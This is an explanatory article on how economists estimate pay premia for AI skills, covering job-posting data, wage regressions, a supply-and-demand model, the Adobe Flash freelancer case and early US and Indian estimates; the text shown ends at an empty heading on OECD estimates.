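# Pay premia for AI skills: evidence from job postings and freelance platforms, 2010 to 2026

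## What an AI skill premium is and how it is estimated

An AI skill premium is the extra pay for work that requires skills in artificial intelligence (AI) or in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. Economists express it as a percentage of the pay for work that does not require those skills. If jobs that require AI skills pay 120 on average and other jobs pay 100, the premium is 20%. Labour economists have measured similar premia for university degrees for decades. To estimate the premium for AI skills, they mostly use online job advertisements, with archives going back to 2010, and records from platforms where clients hire freelancers.

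An AI skill here means any skill in building or using AI that is named in a job advertisement, a contract or a worker's profile. Because this includes both designing a neural network and drafting marketing copy with ChatGPT, some researchers separate AI-developer skills (building, training or maintaining AI systems) from AI-user skills (applying existing AI tools to other work).

Published estimates of the AI skill premium range from about 2% to more than 60%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers compare. A raw premium is a gap in average pay with few or no adjustments. For example, Lightcast's press release *AI Skills Command 28% Salary Premium as Demand Shifts Beyond Tech Industry* (2025) reports that postings with AI skills offer 28% more pay than postings without them, or nearly $18,000 a year, which implies that the other postings average about $64,000.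 Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, collects the job postings used in most of the estimates. An adjusted premium, which is usually much smaller, is the gap that remains when researchers compare jobs that are alike in specified respects, such as occupation, employer, place and year.

### Posted, contracted and received

"Pay" in this literature can mean any of three prices. One is the posted wage, which an employer states in a job advertisement. Employers often state a range, so researchers must reduce it to one number. *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) uses the midpoint and divides annual salaries by 2,080 hours (forty hours a week for a year) to get an hourly wage. A job advertised at 80,000 to 140,000 enters the data as 110,000, regardless of what the person hired earns.

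Koll and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund acknowledge that they cannot see salaries after negotiation. They cite the economists Hazell and Taska, who found that posted wages in Lightcast's data closely track what new hires earn, by state, industry and occupation, in the US government's household survey. This suggests that posted wages are reliable on average, but the finding does not show whether employers inflate the ranges on AI jobs in particular. Many employers also leave pay out of their postings, so the postings that include it may not be representative.

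A contracted price is the rate or sum that a client and a freelancer agree on for a piece of work. It is closer to a market price than a posted wage is, because both parties have accepted it. But a fixed sum can't be converted to an hourly wage unless someone recorded the hours. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, a large freelance platform, and 61% of them were for a fixed sum. Stephany and Teutloff (2022), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, faced this problem with records from a platform that asked not to be named, and used only hourly jobs to calculate wages. Doing the same on a platform with Upwork's mix would exclude most of the contracts.

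Freelancers' profiles also show an hourly rate, which is an asking price rather than a contracted price. Siddiq and Zhang had only the rates shown in March 2026, for workers whose contracts went back to 2021, and they treat these rates as a rough guide to where a worker falls in the price range.

Researchers can also measure the pay workers actually receive, which requires payroll or tax records. This pay can differ from posted wages. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* reports that the pay-data company Payscale found human resources departments were not yet using pay differentials to reward AI skills. That finding is compatible with a premium in posted wages, because an employer may advertise a high salary to attract a machine learning engineer without raising the pay of an existing analyst who has learned the same methods.

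### How a posting comes to count as AI work

Lightcast's software collects job advertisements from more than 220,000 online sources, including job boards and company career pages. It removes duplicates by comparing advertisements within a 60-day window. It then extracts each advertisement's job title, employer, location, any listed pay, and every skill that matches an entry in a catalogue of more than 33,000 skills.

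Researchers decide which of those entries are AI skills and how many of them a posting must mention to count as an AI job. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, use the 279 skills that Lightcast files under artificial intelligence and machine learning, and count a posting as an AI job if it mentions any one of them. Requiring two or three skills did not change the direction or rough size of their results. Koll and colleagues began with "new" skills and had ChatGPT sort them into AI-developer skills, AI-user skills and the rest. They defined a skill as new if fewer than 1% of all the postings that list it date from 2010 or 2011. This rule excludes skills that were already established in 2010, even those closely connected with AI.

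The one-skill rule puts a research scientist in the same group as an office manager who should "know ChatGPT". It also misses jobs that need AI skills when the employer did not list them, and those jobs are then counted in the comparison group. Both errors usually pull the measured premium toward zero. For example, if the true premium is 20%, but one in five tagged postings involves no real AI work and pays the same as untagged postings, the measured premium is 16%.

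A harder problem in comparing years is that the mix of skills tagged as AI changes. The Atlanta Fed's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) reports that employers' requests have shifted from machine learning terms toward terms for AI itself. Premia for 2015 and 2024 can therefore reflect pay for different work, even if the same tagging rule is used for both years.

Freelance records also have skill tags, but who assigns them varies. Stephany and Teutloff use the skills that each project required. Workers choose the tags on their own Upwork profiles, and they have an incentive to overstate their skills.

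### A gap made mostly of job mix

Here is an invented labour market with two occupations.

| | Pay without AI skills | Pay with AI skills | Share of non-AI postings | Share of AI postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 100,000 | 105,000 | 20% | 80% |
| Marketers | 50,000 | 52,500 | 80% | 20% |

In both occupations, postings with AI skills pay 5% more. Average pay across both occupations is 0.8 × 105,000 + 0.2 × 52,500 = 94,500 for AI postings and 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 60,000 for other postings. The raw premium is therefore 94,500 / 60,000 − 1, or 57.5%.

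Most of the 57.5% pay gap in this market is a composition effect, a difference in average pay that comes from a different mix of jobs. Even if AI skills paid nothing extra, AI postings would average 90,000 because four in five of them are for developers, and the raw premium would be 50%. The premium for an AI skill within the same occupation is 5%, which brings the total to 57.5% (1.50 × 1.05 = 1.575).

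Changes in the mix of occupations can also move the premium over time. Suppose AI skills spread into marketing until developers make up only half of AI postings, and nothing else changes. AI postings would then average 78,750 and the raw premium would drop to about 31%, even though every job pays the same as before. This matters in practice because the Atlanta Fed also finds that demand for AI skills is spreading to a broader set of occupations.

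### The wage regression

To get from 57.5% to 5%, researchers fit an equation to all the postings at once. In its basic form it is

log(wage) = b × AI skill + controls + error

"AI skill" equals 1 if the posting asks for one and 0 if it does not. The controls are the other things the researcher knows about the job, and the error is everything else that affects its pay. The researcher wants to estimate b. Stephany and Teutloff, for instance, control for the year, twelve occupational categories and the number of projects the freelancer has completed. They run the equation 962 times, once for each skill in their data. They also calculate the raw premium, which they call a skill ratio. The two measures are nearly equal when the equation has no controls, and they differ more as controls are added.

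Pay is measured in logarithms because pay gaps tend to be proportional. In the invented market, the AI skill adds 5,000 to a developer's pay and 2,500 to a marketer's, but it adds the same 0.049 to the logarithm of both. The coefficient b is therefore in log points, which can be converted to a percentage with exp(b) − 1. The conversion hardly matters for small values, since 0.05 becomes 5.1%, but 0.30 becomes 35% and 0.50 becomes 65%.

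Some papers report the coefficient directly as a percentage instead of converting it. Stephany and Teutloff do this, so their average premium of 21% for AI skills should be about 23%. *Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2023) reports a coefficient of 0.23 in UK postings as 23%, but the formula gives 26%. The error understates the premium. It is small compared with the differences that controls make, but it matters when comparing estimates from several papers.

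The most important controls are fixed effects, which give each group of observations its own baseline so that b reflects only differences within groups. With occupation fixed effects, the equation compares developers with developers and marketers with marketers, and in the invented market it gives the 5%. With firm-by-year fixed effects, it compares postings from the same firm in the same year. If every posting in a group lists AI skills, or none does, that group contributes nothing to b because there is nothing within it to compare.

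Koll and colleagues find that the estimated premium shrinks as they compare more similar postings. Their broadest analysis covers all new skills, including AI skills, in 53.4 million US postings from 2020 to 2024. With controls for occupation, industry and county, each by year, postings that list a new skill pay 0.0628 log points more, or 6.5%. Adding firm fixed effects reduces the premium to 0.0421, so about a third of the original gap existed because high-paying firms list new skills more often. In the strictest version, which compares postings within the same firm and year and within the same combination of industry, occupation, county and year, the premium is 0.0234, or 2.4%. All of these versions also control for the number of skills a posting lists, because demanding jobs have long lists and their higher pay might otherwise be attributed to the new skill.

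The strictest comparison excludes about 7.5 million of the 53.4 million postings because they have no counterpart left to compare with. Using the midpoints of pay ranges also affects the estimate. When Koll and colleagues kept only postings that state a single figure, the strictest estimate fell from 0.0234 to 0.0135. They suggest that firms that post a single figure have more standardised pay, but wide ranges with generous upper ends would produce the same pattern.

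How fully a premium is adjusted depends on the paper's controls. Castaneda and colleagues describe an adjusted premium of almost 30% in US postings at the end of 2025. They control for industry, required education and experience, state and time, but not occupation. A developer job and a marketing job in the same industry can both require a bachelor's degree and three years' experience, and any pay gap that remains between them is counted in the premium. Castaneda and colleagues raise a similar concern about small firms, where an AI job may differ more from the typical posting than it does at large firms. That difference alone would make the premium at small firms look bigger.

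The right controls depend on the question, so the estimate with the most controls is not necessarily the right one. In the invented market, a marketer who learns machine learning and becomes a developer goes from 50,000 to 105,000, but a regression with occupation fixed effects counts only 5,000 of that 55,000 gain. Firm fixed effects likewise exclude any gain from moving to a better-paying firm. For a worker deciding whether to retrain, those moves may be the main reason to do it, though the move into development surely takes other skills as well. An employer deciding how much to add to the salary of an existing job when it comes to require AI skills needs the narrower comparison.

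### What a single number hides

No set of controls covers everything about the worker. People who pick up AI skills early may be quicker, more ambitious or better connected than their colleagues, and would earn more even without the skills. For example, if able workers earn 0.20 log points more than others regardless of AI skills, and 70% of workers with AI skills are able, against 30% of the rest, the regression adds 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 to the premium. A true effect of 0.05 then shows up as 0.13. Stephany and Teutloff can control for a freelancer's past projects but not for age, gender or formal education, which their records lack. Job postings don't describe workers, but they have a similar problem because a firm that wants an exceptional hire may both raise the salary and list more skills. Separating skill from ability requires a design in which one varies and the other does not, such as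 a hiring experiment.

The premium also averages over workers for whom the same skill has very different value. Economists call two skills complementary when each is worth more in combination with the other. Stephany and Teutloff give the example of logo design, which graphic design clients usually want together with illustration but which is of little use to someone who translates Korean. Similarly, machine learning may add a lot to a statistician's pay and almost nothing to a copywriter's. So b has no single true value that a better regression could find, and an estimate of it blends these effects in whatever proportions the data contain. Stephany and Teutloff attribute the high average price of AI skills partly to the number and value of the skills that freelancers can combine them with.

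### The premium as a relative price

The regression measures the premium. To explain why it moves, economists borrow a model they built for university graduates. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, use it to follow the pay of US college graduates from 1914 to 2017. Rewritten for AI skills, it is

ln(wA/wN) = (1/σ)[D − ln(A/N)]

Here wA is the wage of workers with AI skills and wN the wage of workers without them, so the left side is the premium in log points. A and N are the quantities of the two kinds of labour. D is an index of how far technology and tastes shift demand toward AI skills. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily employers replace one kind of worker with the other when relative wages change.

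The equation above assumes that total output depends on both kinds of labour through a formula with a constant σ, and that each worker earns what one more worker of that kind would add to output. Dividing one wage by the other and taking logarithms then gives the equation. D is in the same units as the logarithm of A/N, so if D rises by 0.30, employers would want the ratio of AI-skilled workers to others to be about 35% higher at an unchanged premium.

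If demand rises by 0.30, the relative supply of AI-skilled workers rises by 0.15, and σ is 1.5, the premium rises by (0.30 − 0.15) / 1.5 = 0.10, for example from 0.20 (22%) to 0.30 (35%). With a σ of 3, it would rise by only 0.05, because employers who can easily use other workers instead will not pay much more for AI-skilled ones.

If demand still rises by 0.30 but supply rises by 0.45, as more people take courses and more graduates arrive, the premium falls by 0.10. Employers want and employ more AI-skilled workers than before, but pay them a smaller premium. The change in the premium depends on the difference between the growth rates of demand and supply, and a high premium itself gives people a reason to learn the skill.

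The college wage premium has also moved with supply and demand. Autor and colleagues estimate that relative demand for college graduates grew by 0.027 log points a year between 1939 and 1979, while supply grew by 0.031 and the premium fell by about 0.002 a year. From 1979 to 2017, demand growth rose to 0.033 a year, but supply growth slowed to 0.021 and the premium rose by 0.007 a year. They attribute 62% of this reversal to the slowdown in supply.

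The model measures demand less precisely than those decimals suggest. Nobody observes demand (D) directly, so Autor and colleagues infer it from wages and quantities. The result depends on σ, which they put at about 1.62 and most other studies place between 1 and 2.5. If the AI premium rose by 0.10 while supply rose by 0.15, demand must have risen by 0.25 with a σ of 1, and by 0.40 with a σ of 2.5. Those values of σ also describe college and high-school workers across a whole economy, and σ may well be higher for a narrow skill that a competent programmer can learn in a few months.

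A rising share of job postings that ask for AI skills is good evidence that D is rising, but it doesn't measure A, and the premium depends on both. Because the premium is a ratio, it can also rise when AI-skilled workers gain nothing. If their pay stays at 105,000 while pay for comparable work without AI skills falls from 100,000 to 95,000, the premium rises from 5% to 10.5%. The premium can also hold steady while demand for a skill declines. In the model, if demand falls by 0.30 and workers leave at the same rate, the premium does not change.

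## Adobe Flash freelancers after 2010: demand fell and hourly pay did not

Freelance Adobe Flash developers were close to this last case. Flash was a popular set of tools for making games, advertisements and animations that ran in a web browser. On April 29, 2010, Steve Jobs, then chief executive of Apple, published an open letter announcing that Apple's phones and tablets would not support Flash. Android dropped it soon afterwards, and in 2017 Adobe announced that it would end all support for Flash by the end of 2020.

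Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, followed the market for Flash work on a large freelance platform before and after the letter. This working paper contains the detailed figures, and a revised version appeared in a journal in 2025. The Upjohn Institute's description of the research grant, *The Effect of Demand Shocks on Human Capital Acquisition Strategies* (2016), identifies the platform as Upwork, formerly oDesk.

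It is usually hard to tell whether demand or supply changed a skill's price. Here the initial change was clearly in demand, because Apple's decision had nothing to do with how many people knew Flash or what they charged.

### Fewer jobs at about the same price

Clients on the platform label each job with up to ten skills from a fixed list. The platform records contracted prices and, for hourly jobs, the hours worked. Horton and Tambe compared Flash with PHP, a programming language for websites and historically the most requested skill on the platform. Openings for the two skills moved together until the letter and then diverged. Between 2010 and 2015, Flash openings fell by more than 80%.

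After a fall like that, one would expect crowds of Flash developers to compete for the remaining jobs and undercut each other. But the number of applications per Flash opening kept tracking the number for PHP. Clients did not find it easier to fill Flash jobs either, and the average hourly wage of the people they hired stayed about level with PHP wages. (The wage estimates become imprecise toward the end, when few Flash jobs were left.)

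Soon after the letter, more developers were leaving Flash than entering it, even though the freelance platform as a whole was growing rapidly. Departures peaked about five months after the letter. The number of active Flash workers fell faster than the total hours of Flash work, so the average for those who remained rose from about 40 hours a month to nearly 60.

Pay for a given job could still have fallen without lowering the average, if lower-paid jobs disappeared. Suppose half of all Flash jobs pay $15 an hour and half pay $25, for an average of $20. If every rate falls by 20%, to $12 and $20, and the cheaper jobs then disappear, the average is still $20. Something like this may have happened with Flash. One developer told Horton and Tambe that the remaining jobs were "highly specialist", because clients had moved their more general work to HTML5, the web standard that succeeded Flash.

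### Following the same developers

To see what happened to individuals, Horton and Tambe compared 1,397 developers who had done Flash work before the letter with 1,342 who had not. They chose the second group to resemble the first in time on the platform, average wage, hours, earnings and number of job applications. They then subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the Flash group (a difference-in-differences design), which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the growth of the platform.

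The estimated effect on hourly pay was almost exactly zero, but hours fell by about 10%, so Flash developers probably earned less in total. The effects were larger for those who had specialised in Flash. For a developer who had worked on nothing else, the estimates imply about 20% fewer hours and about 10% more applications sent. Flash developers also started applying for jobs less like their previous ones while Flash openings were still fairly plentiful.

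This comparison covers developers' pay for all work, so it is better evidence of how the developers fared than of the price of Flash work. The median developer in the Flash group had spent only about 13% of earlier hours on Flash projects. Horton and Tambe argue that selection is unlikely to explain their results, since Flash developers were no more likely than the others to leave the platform. But developers can stay on the platform and stop taking Flash jobs, and that kind of selection could keep the average Flash wage from falling.

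Their 2017 survey of 186 former Flash developers still active on the platform gave less clear results than the wage data. About half reported a significant fall in their Flash hours, and about 30% reported a significant fall in their Flash wages. Together, the evidence suggests that the hourly price of Flash work fell little, if at all, and certainly by far less than demand.

### Why developers left before the wage fell

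Horton and Tambe doubt the obvious explanation for why pay did not fall, which is that Flash developers could do other work equally well and would have left over even a tiny pay cut. They point out that learning Flash took months or years and that the experience did not fully carry over to other work. They estimate that additional Flash experience raised a developer's pay for other work by about two-thirds as much as the same amount of non-Flash experience. The margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be small.

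*The Death of a Technical Skill* attributes the steady hourly pay to developers looking ahead. A project pays a wage, but it also provides experience that can raise later wages. The published version treats this expected benefit as a form of "nonwage compensation". Apple's letter immediately reduced the benefit for Flash work, while the wage was still the same. A developer who would have taken a Flash project for $20 an hour in 2009 might want more in 2011, because the experience was no longer expected to raise later wages.

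Horton and Tambe set this out in a model in which everyone works for two periods. Suppose that an experienced developer in a lasting skill earns $50 an hour, a beginner is 80% as productive and earns $40, and people value a dollar in the second period at 90 cents today. A beginner who chooses the lasting skill earns 40 now and 50 later, which is worth 40 + 0.9 × 50 = 85. A beginner who chooses a skill that will disappear after one period must start again elsewhere, at 40, which is worth only 36 today. The dying skill therefore has to pay this beginner 49 now, or 22.5% more than the lasting skill. In general,

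dying-skill wage / lasting-skill wage = 1 + β(1 − y)/y

where y is a beginner's productivity as a share of an experienced worker's (0.8 in the example) and β is the value today of a dollar in the second period (0.9).

The wage can also fall in this model. Developers who already know the declining skill have only one period left to work, so they will stay for anything above $40, which is what they would earn as beginners elsewhere. If demand drops so far that they can do all the work, clients no longer need to attract newcomers, and the wage can fall as low as $40. With the numbers above, newcomers stop arriving once demand has fallen by about a third.

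Horton and Tambe place Flash in the milder case, where some newcomers still arrive, because Flash wages held and some people kept entering. The flat wage therefore can't also be used to test the model. The 80% fall is well over a third, too. The decline took several years, which surely gave people time to leave, but a two-period model can't represent a gradual exit.

Differences in asking rates by age provide better evidence. Horton and Tambe estimated developers' ages from the year they finished school and split them into three groups. After the letter, the youngest group asked for more money on Flash projects than on other projects. The gap was larger in the middle group, whose members had probably built up more Flash experience, and hard to see in the oldest. This fits the theory, since people near the end of a career have less reason to care what a skill will be worth in ten years. Horton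 and Tambe acknowledge that some developers may have disliked working with an outdated tool, but that would not obviously explain the differences by age.

Although the average effect on pay was zero, the oldest Flash developers saw large falls in both hourly pay and hours relative to similar developers without Flash experience. The youngest, if anything, gained. Flash developers who listed HTML5 on their profiles worked more hours after the letter, and those who knew C++ or Java earned more per hour than those who did not. Developers whose listed skills were mostly other Adobe products lost hours.

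### Where supply adjusts more slowly

Flash developers were unusually well placed to switch to other work. Contracts on the platform were short, clients risked little by trying someone new, and there were many related skills to move into. About 1,900 people with Flash experience were active on the platform before the letter, among more than 250,000 who had applied for at least one job, so the group was small enough to move into other work without lowering pay for it.

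Workers who lose jobs in mass layoffs usually do worse than Flash freelancers did. MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020), a summary of a talk by Tambe, cites earnings losses of about 15% or more in earlier studies of layoffs and plant closings. Falling demand can also hurt freelancers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on freelance writing and translation after the release of ChatGPT, which found that the number of jobs fell faster than the number of freelancers and competition intensified.

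*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies an older case, the American teamsters who drove horse-drawn wagons before motor trucks became common. The number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920, yet by 1919 their pay relative to similar trades was 8.1% higher than in 1913–1916. Young men were avoiding the job, while the oldest workers became more likely to enter it. Trucks then arrived in large numbers after the First World War, and teamsters' relative pay fell 19.8% in a single year.

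The teamster wages are union rates from five cities, and the earlier rise is only marginally significant, so its exact size is unreliable. The later fall is much clearer, and it suggests that pay for a declining skill holds up only as long as workers leave about as fast as demand falls.

### The same logic for a rising skill

If workers want extra pay to use a skill that is becoming obsolete, they should accept less to learn one that will pay more later. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that a beginner expects AI experience to raise second-period pay from $50 to $60 an hour. The additional $10 is worth $9 today, so the beginner would start in AI work for $31 an hour instead of $40. Experienced AI workers could still earn a large premium because there are few of them. Averaging the pay of both groups would understate what AI experience is worth.

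The large premium for experienced workers lasts only until supply catches up with demand, which takes longer for some skills than others. Supply may well grow more slowly in a rising skill such as machine learning than it shrank in Flash, because becoming a competent machine learning engineer takes much longer than deciding to stop bidding on Flash projects. Writing good instructions for a chatbot takes much less time to learn, so any premium for it should disappear sooner.

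This is an inference from the Flash case, because Horton and Tambe did not track pay for a skill that was growing in demand. Their nearest evidence is a survey in which developers said they cut their bids by about 40% on average when starting with a new skill. Part of that discount must be due to beginners working more slowly and making more mistakes. The figure also reflects what developers remembered or believed about their own bidding, and the survey missed everyone who had left the platform.

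*Paying to Program?* (Tambe, Ye and Cappelli, 2019) tested the idea more directly, using the current and desired pay of over 50,000 information technology workers who had posted résumés on a US job board. People who used emerging technologies asked for 2% to 4% more to move than similar workers with the same current pay, and about 5% more if their employer encouraged learning. On a salary of $100,000, 5% means they valued the chance to work with the new technology at about $5,000 a year.

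These workers may have liked their jobs for other reasons or been more confident about what they could get. But the effect was stronger among young workers and in places where many employers wanted new skills, and those who used emerging technologies also changed jobs sooner. People who were merely comfortable in their jobs would have stayed longer. A discount of this size is small next to most published AI premia, so it could hide part of a premium but would rarely hide all of it.

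Workers can also be wrong about a skill's future. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2021) used French employment records to follow skilled workers who started their careers in information and communication technology during the boom of the late 1990s. They started out earning 5% more than similar workers in other sectors, but fifteen years later they earned 6% less. A later version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), attributes the losses to skills that went out of date quickly rather than to the bust that followed.

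The French workers received a premium when they entered a promising field, rather than taking a pay cut to get in, but for many of them it was poor compensation for skills that didn't last. Some of the premium for AI skills could also be compensation for skills that won't last, since the tools change every few months and workers who expect their knowledge to become outdated quickly have reason to ask for more now. A wage regression would include that extra pay in the same coefficient as a premium for scarcity.

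## US job postings, 2010 to 2019: the first large estimates

*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of pay for AI skills. It used the US job postings that Lightcast collected from 2010 to 2019, the decade when employers began to seek machine learning specialists in earnest. Its main estimate was a pay premium of 11%, which later researchers use as a benchmark. They have also borrowed its list of AI skills. *Labour Economics* published a revised version in 2021 with Alekseeva as first author.

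The list comes from Lightcast's catalogue and contains AI methods and the software packages used to apply them. Typical entries are "machine learning", "neural networks" and "natural language processing" (getting computers to handle human language). A posting counted as an AI vacancy if it required at least one entry on the list.

Nearly all of these are AI-developer skills. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and an employer who wanted AI skills in 2016 usually wanted someone who could train a model. The 11% is therefore a pay premium for a technical specialism, and it is weak evidence of what an office worker gains by learning to use a chatbot.

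Few US postings stated a wage in those years. Koll and colleagues note that earlier postings often omitted pay or gave only a broad range. The pay figures therefore come from the few employers who chose to advertise it, while the demand figures can include all the postings.

### Which employers wanted machine learning

Demand for AI skills was highest in information technology occupations, followed by architecture and engineering, the sciences, and management. By sector, it was highest in information, professional services and finance.

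Green and Lamby (2023) give shares for narrower occupations in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They applied the same skill list to Lightcast's US postings for 2019.

| Occupation | Share of postings requiring AI skills |
|---|---|
| Statisticians, mathematicians and actuaries | 5.2% |
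| Software developers | 4.9% |
| Managers of IT services | 4.3% |
| Specialists in databases and networks | 3.6% |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 3.2% |

Even among postings for software developers, about 95% mentioned no AI skill. Across all occupations, less than 1% of postings mentioned one. The share was similar under the stricter definition in *Demand for AI skills in jobs* (Squicciarini and Nachtigall, 2021), which required two AI skills from different categories, such as a method and a software library. An update of their work put the US share at 0.6% in 2019.

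The growth came almost entirely from employers requesting AI skills more often within the same occupations. Growth in the technical occupations themselves contributed little.

Livestock farmers also appear among Green and Lamby's ten most AI-intensive occupations. Farms seldom advertise online, and the few jobs they do post there tend to be technical. The same bias probably exists in a milder form elsewhere, because employers are more likely to advertise skilled jobs online than unskilled ones.

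Azar and colleagues also found that firms with more demand for AI skills had higher stock market values, held more cash and spent more on research and development. This is a comparison between firms, so it can't show whether AI made them rich or whether rich firms could afford AI specialists. Either way, a simple comparison of pay in AI postings and all other postings would partly compare rich firms with poorer ones.

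### From 11% to 5%

The wage regressions control for such differences step by step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, by Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen, summarises the results from the 2021 version.

The regression controls for the other skills that a posting lists, because a machine learning job usually requires programming and statistics too, and employers pay for those whether or not AI is involved. It also controls for the local labour market, since AI jobs cluster in expensive cities. With these controls and firm fixed effects, postings that listed AI skills offered 11% higher pay than postings from the same employer that did not. The premium falls to 5% when the regression compares only postings with the same job title at the same firm.

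The premium falls because firms ask for AI skills more often in postings for their better-paid job titles. Suppose a firm advertises for engineers at $100,000 and senior engineers at $120,000, and adds 5% to either salary if the job requires machine learning. Half of its AI postings are for senior engineers, compared with a fifth of its other postings. The AI postings then average $115,500 and the others $104,000, a gap of 11%, even though the skill adds only 5% to either salary.

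The premium is 0.104 log points (about 11%) within firms and 0.049 within job titles, so differences between job titles account for slightly more than half of the within-firm premium.

That half belongs in the premium only if the titles pay more because of the AI skill. If a title mainly reflects seniority, as in the example, the 11% overstates what the skill is worth. But a firm that pays its "machine learning engineers" more than its "software engineers" is presumably paying for machine learning, and the comparison within titles leaves that out. If every posting for a machine learning engineer lists an AI skill, the title contributes nothing to the 5%, because the firm has no postings for that job without an AI skill to compare them with. The 5% therefore comes from jobs such as data analyst, where the skill is optional and probably matters less.

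Some employers mention machine learning in only some of their postings for the same work. This also lowers both estimates, and it lowers the narrower one (5%) more than the broader one (11%) because the narrower one compares postings that are otherwise alike. For a specialist, the skill is probably worth closer to 11% than to 5%.

Green and colleagues also report that AI skills carried a higher premium than software, cognitive and management skills, all of which are common in well-paid jobs. Employers were evidently paying for more than general technical ability. Koll and colleagues later used finer controls and postings from 2020 to 2024, and found a premium of about 9% for skills used to build AI.

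The missing wages could still have distorted the US result. If firms stated pay mainly when it was attractive, and did so more often for AI jobs, the estimated premium would be too high. Data from India provide a check, because the largest jobs website there requires employers to enter a salary range. *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 15.5 million of the site's service-sector postings from 2010 to 2019. The share requiring AI skills rose from 0.37% in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019, and these postings offered 13% to 17% more pay after controlling for a range of fixed effects.

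The premium is of similar size in the Indian data, where hardly any salaries are missing, so it is less likely that the US figure comes mainly from selective disclosure of salaries. However, India's labour market is very different, and the controls are not identical.

### Why managers had the highest premium

Azar and colleagues found the highest wage premium for AI skills in management, although it ranked only fourth in demand for them. Green and colleagues take this as a sign that employers value people who understand how AI fits into the wider production process. This would be a case of complementarity, since knowing what a machine learning model can do is worth more to someone who decides where the firm will use one.

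Four of the same economists looked for effects on the firms themselves in *AI Adoption and Firm Performance* (Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues, 2020). They measured each firm's AI adoption by its demand for AI skills in job postings. Firms that had adopted more AI also had faster sales growth, and AI skills among managers accounted for this link. The economists found no robust relationship between AI adoption and productivity.

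That is only modest support for complementarity. If managers with AI skills helped their firms use the technology well, we would expect productivity to rise eventually. Sales growth has a simpler explanation, since fast-growing firms have the money and the need to hire expensive managers. The OECD report *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* found that the US firms posting the most AI jobs were more likely than other AI employers to want technical expertise combined with leadership, innovation and problem-solving. This shows that employers wanted the combination, but not how much they paid for it.

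The managers' premium may also reflect differences between the jobs grouped under "management", which range from running a data science team to running a shoe shop. A manager who needs machine learning probably leads a technical team, and managers of technical teams are well paid anyway. Controls for other skills and for the firm remove some of this difference, but managers' pay varies so widely that a good deal could remain. The ranking is believable, since complementarity and the mix of jobs both push managers to the top, but the premium is not an estimate of how much a manager's pay would rise after taking a machine learning course.

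### Higher pay for the other jobs at AI firms

Firms with a high share of AI vacancies also offered higher pay in vacancies that required no AI skills. One possible reason is that AI makes the AI specialists' colleagues more productive. Another is that these firms were rich and paid everyone well, which fits their high market values and large cash holdings.

The 11% premium accounts for firms that pay all their staff more, but not for firms that pay only certain groups more. If a firm pays its engineers well above the market rate and its receptionists the market rate, and most of its AI postings are for technical staff, some of the engineers' higher pay would appear as a premium for AI skills. Comparing postings with the same job title largely solves this problem, which is a reason to take the lower estimate of 5% seriously.

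Tracking other workers' pay after a firm starts hiring AI specialists could help separate the effect of richer firms from that of more productive colleagues. Copestake and colleagues tried to do this in India. They compared hiring in 2010–2012 with hiring in 2017–2019, treating each firm's operations in a city as one unit. They excluded information technology and education to focus on businesses that use AI rather than produce it.

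Firms that hire AI specialists may be growing or shrinking for other reasons, so Copestake and colleagues needed differences in AI hiring that did not depend on firms' recent fortunes. They started with the jobs each establishment was hiring for in 2010. Some of these, such as actuary and civil engineer, involve tasks that later patented AI inventions were designed to perform. Establishments with many such jobs went on to demand more AI skills, and the researchers used only the part of the increase that the 2010 jobs predicted.

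A 1% increase in the growth of AI vacancies reduced growth in the median wage offered for non-AI jobs by 2.6 percentage points, mostly because the establishments advertised relatively fewer skilled managerial jobs. With the mix of occupations held constant, wage offers fell significantly only for the top 1% of jobs.

The method assumes that an establishment's jobs in 2010 affected later wages only through AI. This is a strong assumption, because demand for civil engineers and actuaries could have changed for many other reasons. Still, nothing in the Indian results suggests that hiring AI specialists raised their colleagues' pay. Unless American firms were very different, AI-intensive firms probably paid more for non-AI jobs because they were already rich.

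### Were AI specialists simply better workers?

Surveys of workers come somewhat closer than job postings to separating skill from ability. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) uses a 2021 survey of 46,213 employees in 29 European countries. Respondents reported whether they wrote computer programs at work and whether those programs used AI methods such as machine learning.

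Pouliakas and colleagues compared AI programmers with other programmers, who have much the same training and could plausibly learn the same methods. The AI programmers earned significantly more on average. The researchers then estimated how much of the pay gap could be explained by measured differences between the two groups, and a large part remained unexplained.

An unexplained gap could mean that the market rewards AI skills, or that the cleverest programmers have moved into AI, because the survey can't measure cleverness very well. Pouliakas and colleagues found tentative evidence that performance-based pay made up a larger share of AI programmers' earnings, and such pay tends to attract people who expect to perform well. The gap could therefore still reflect better workers, though it is now a gap between people in similar jobs. The performance-based pay also suggests that posted wages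 may miss some of what AI specialists earn.

The survey may overcount AI developers. By their own accounts, 7.9% of workers with at least an upper secondary education were AI developers, while Green and Lamby estimate that only 0.34% of all employed people in OECD countries had AI skills in 2019. Pouliakas and colleagues excluded 401 less-educated respondents who said they programmed with AI, because many worked in sales, crafts or elementary jobs and may have confused using an application with programming one. Some of the remaining respondents may have made the same mistake. If they earned less than real AI developers, the survey understates the premium.

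### The OECD's estimates for other countries

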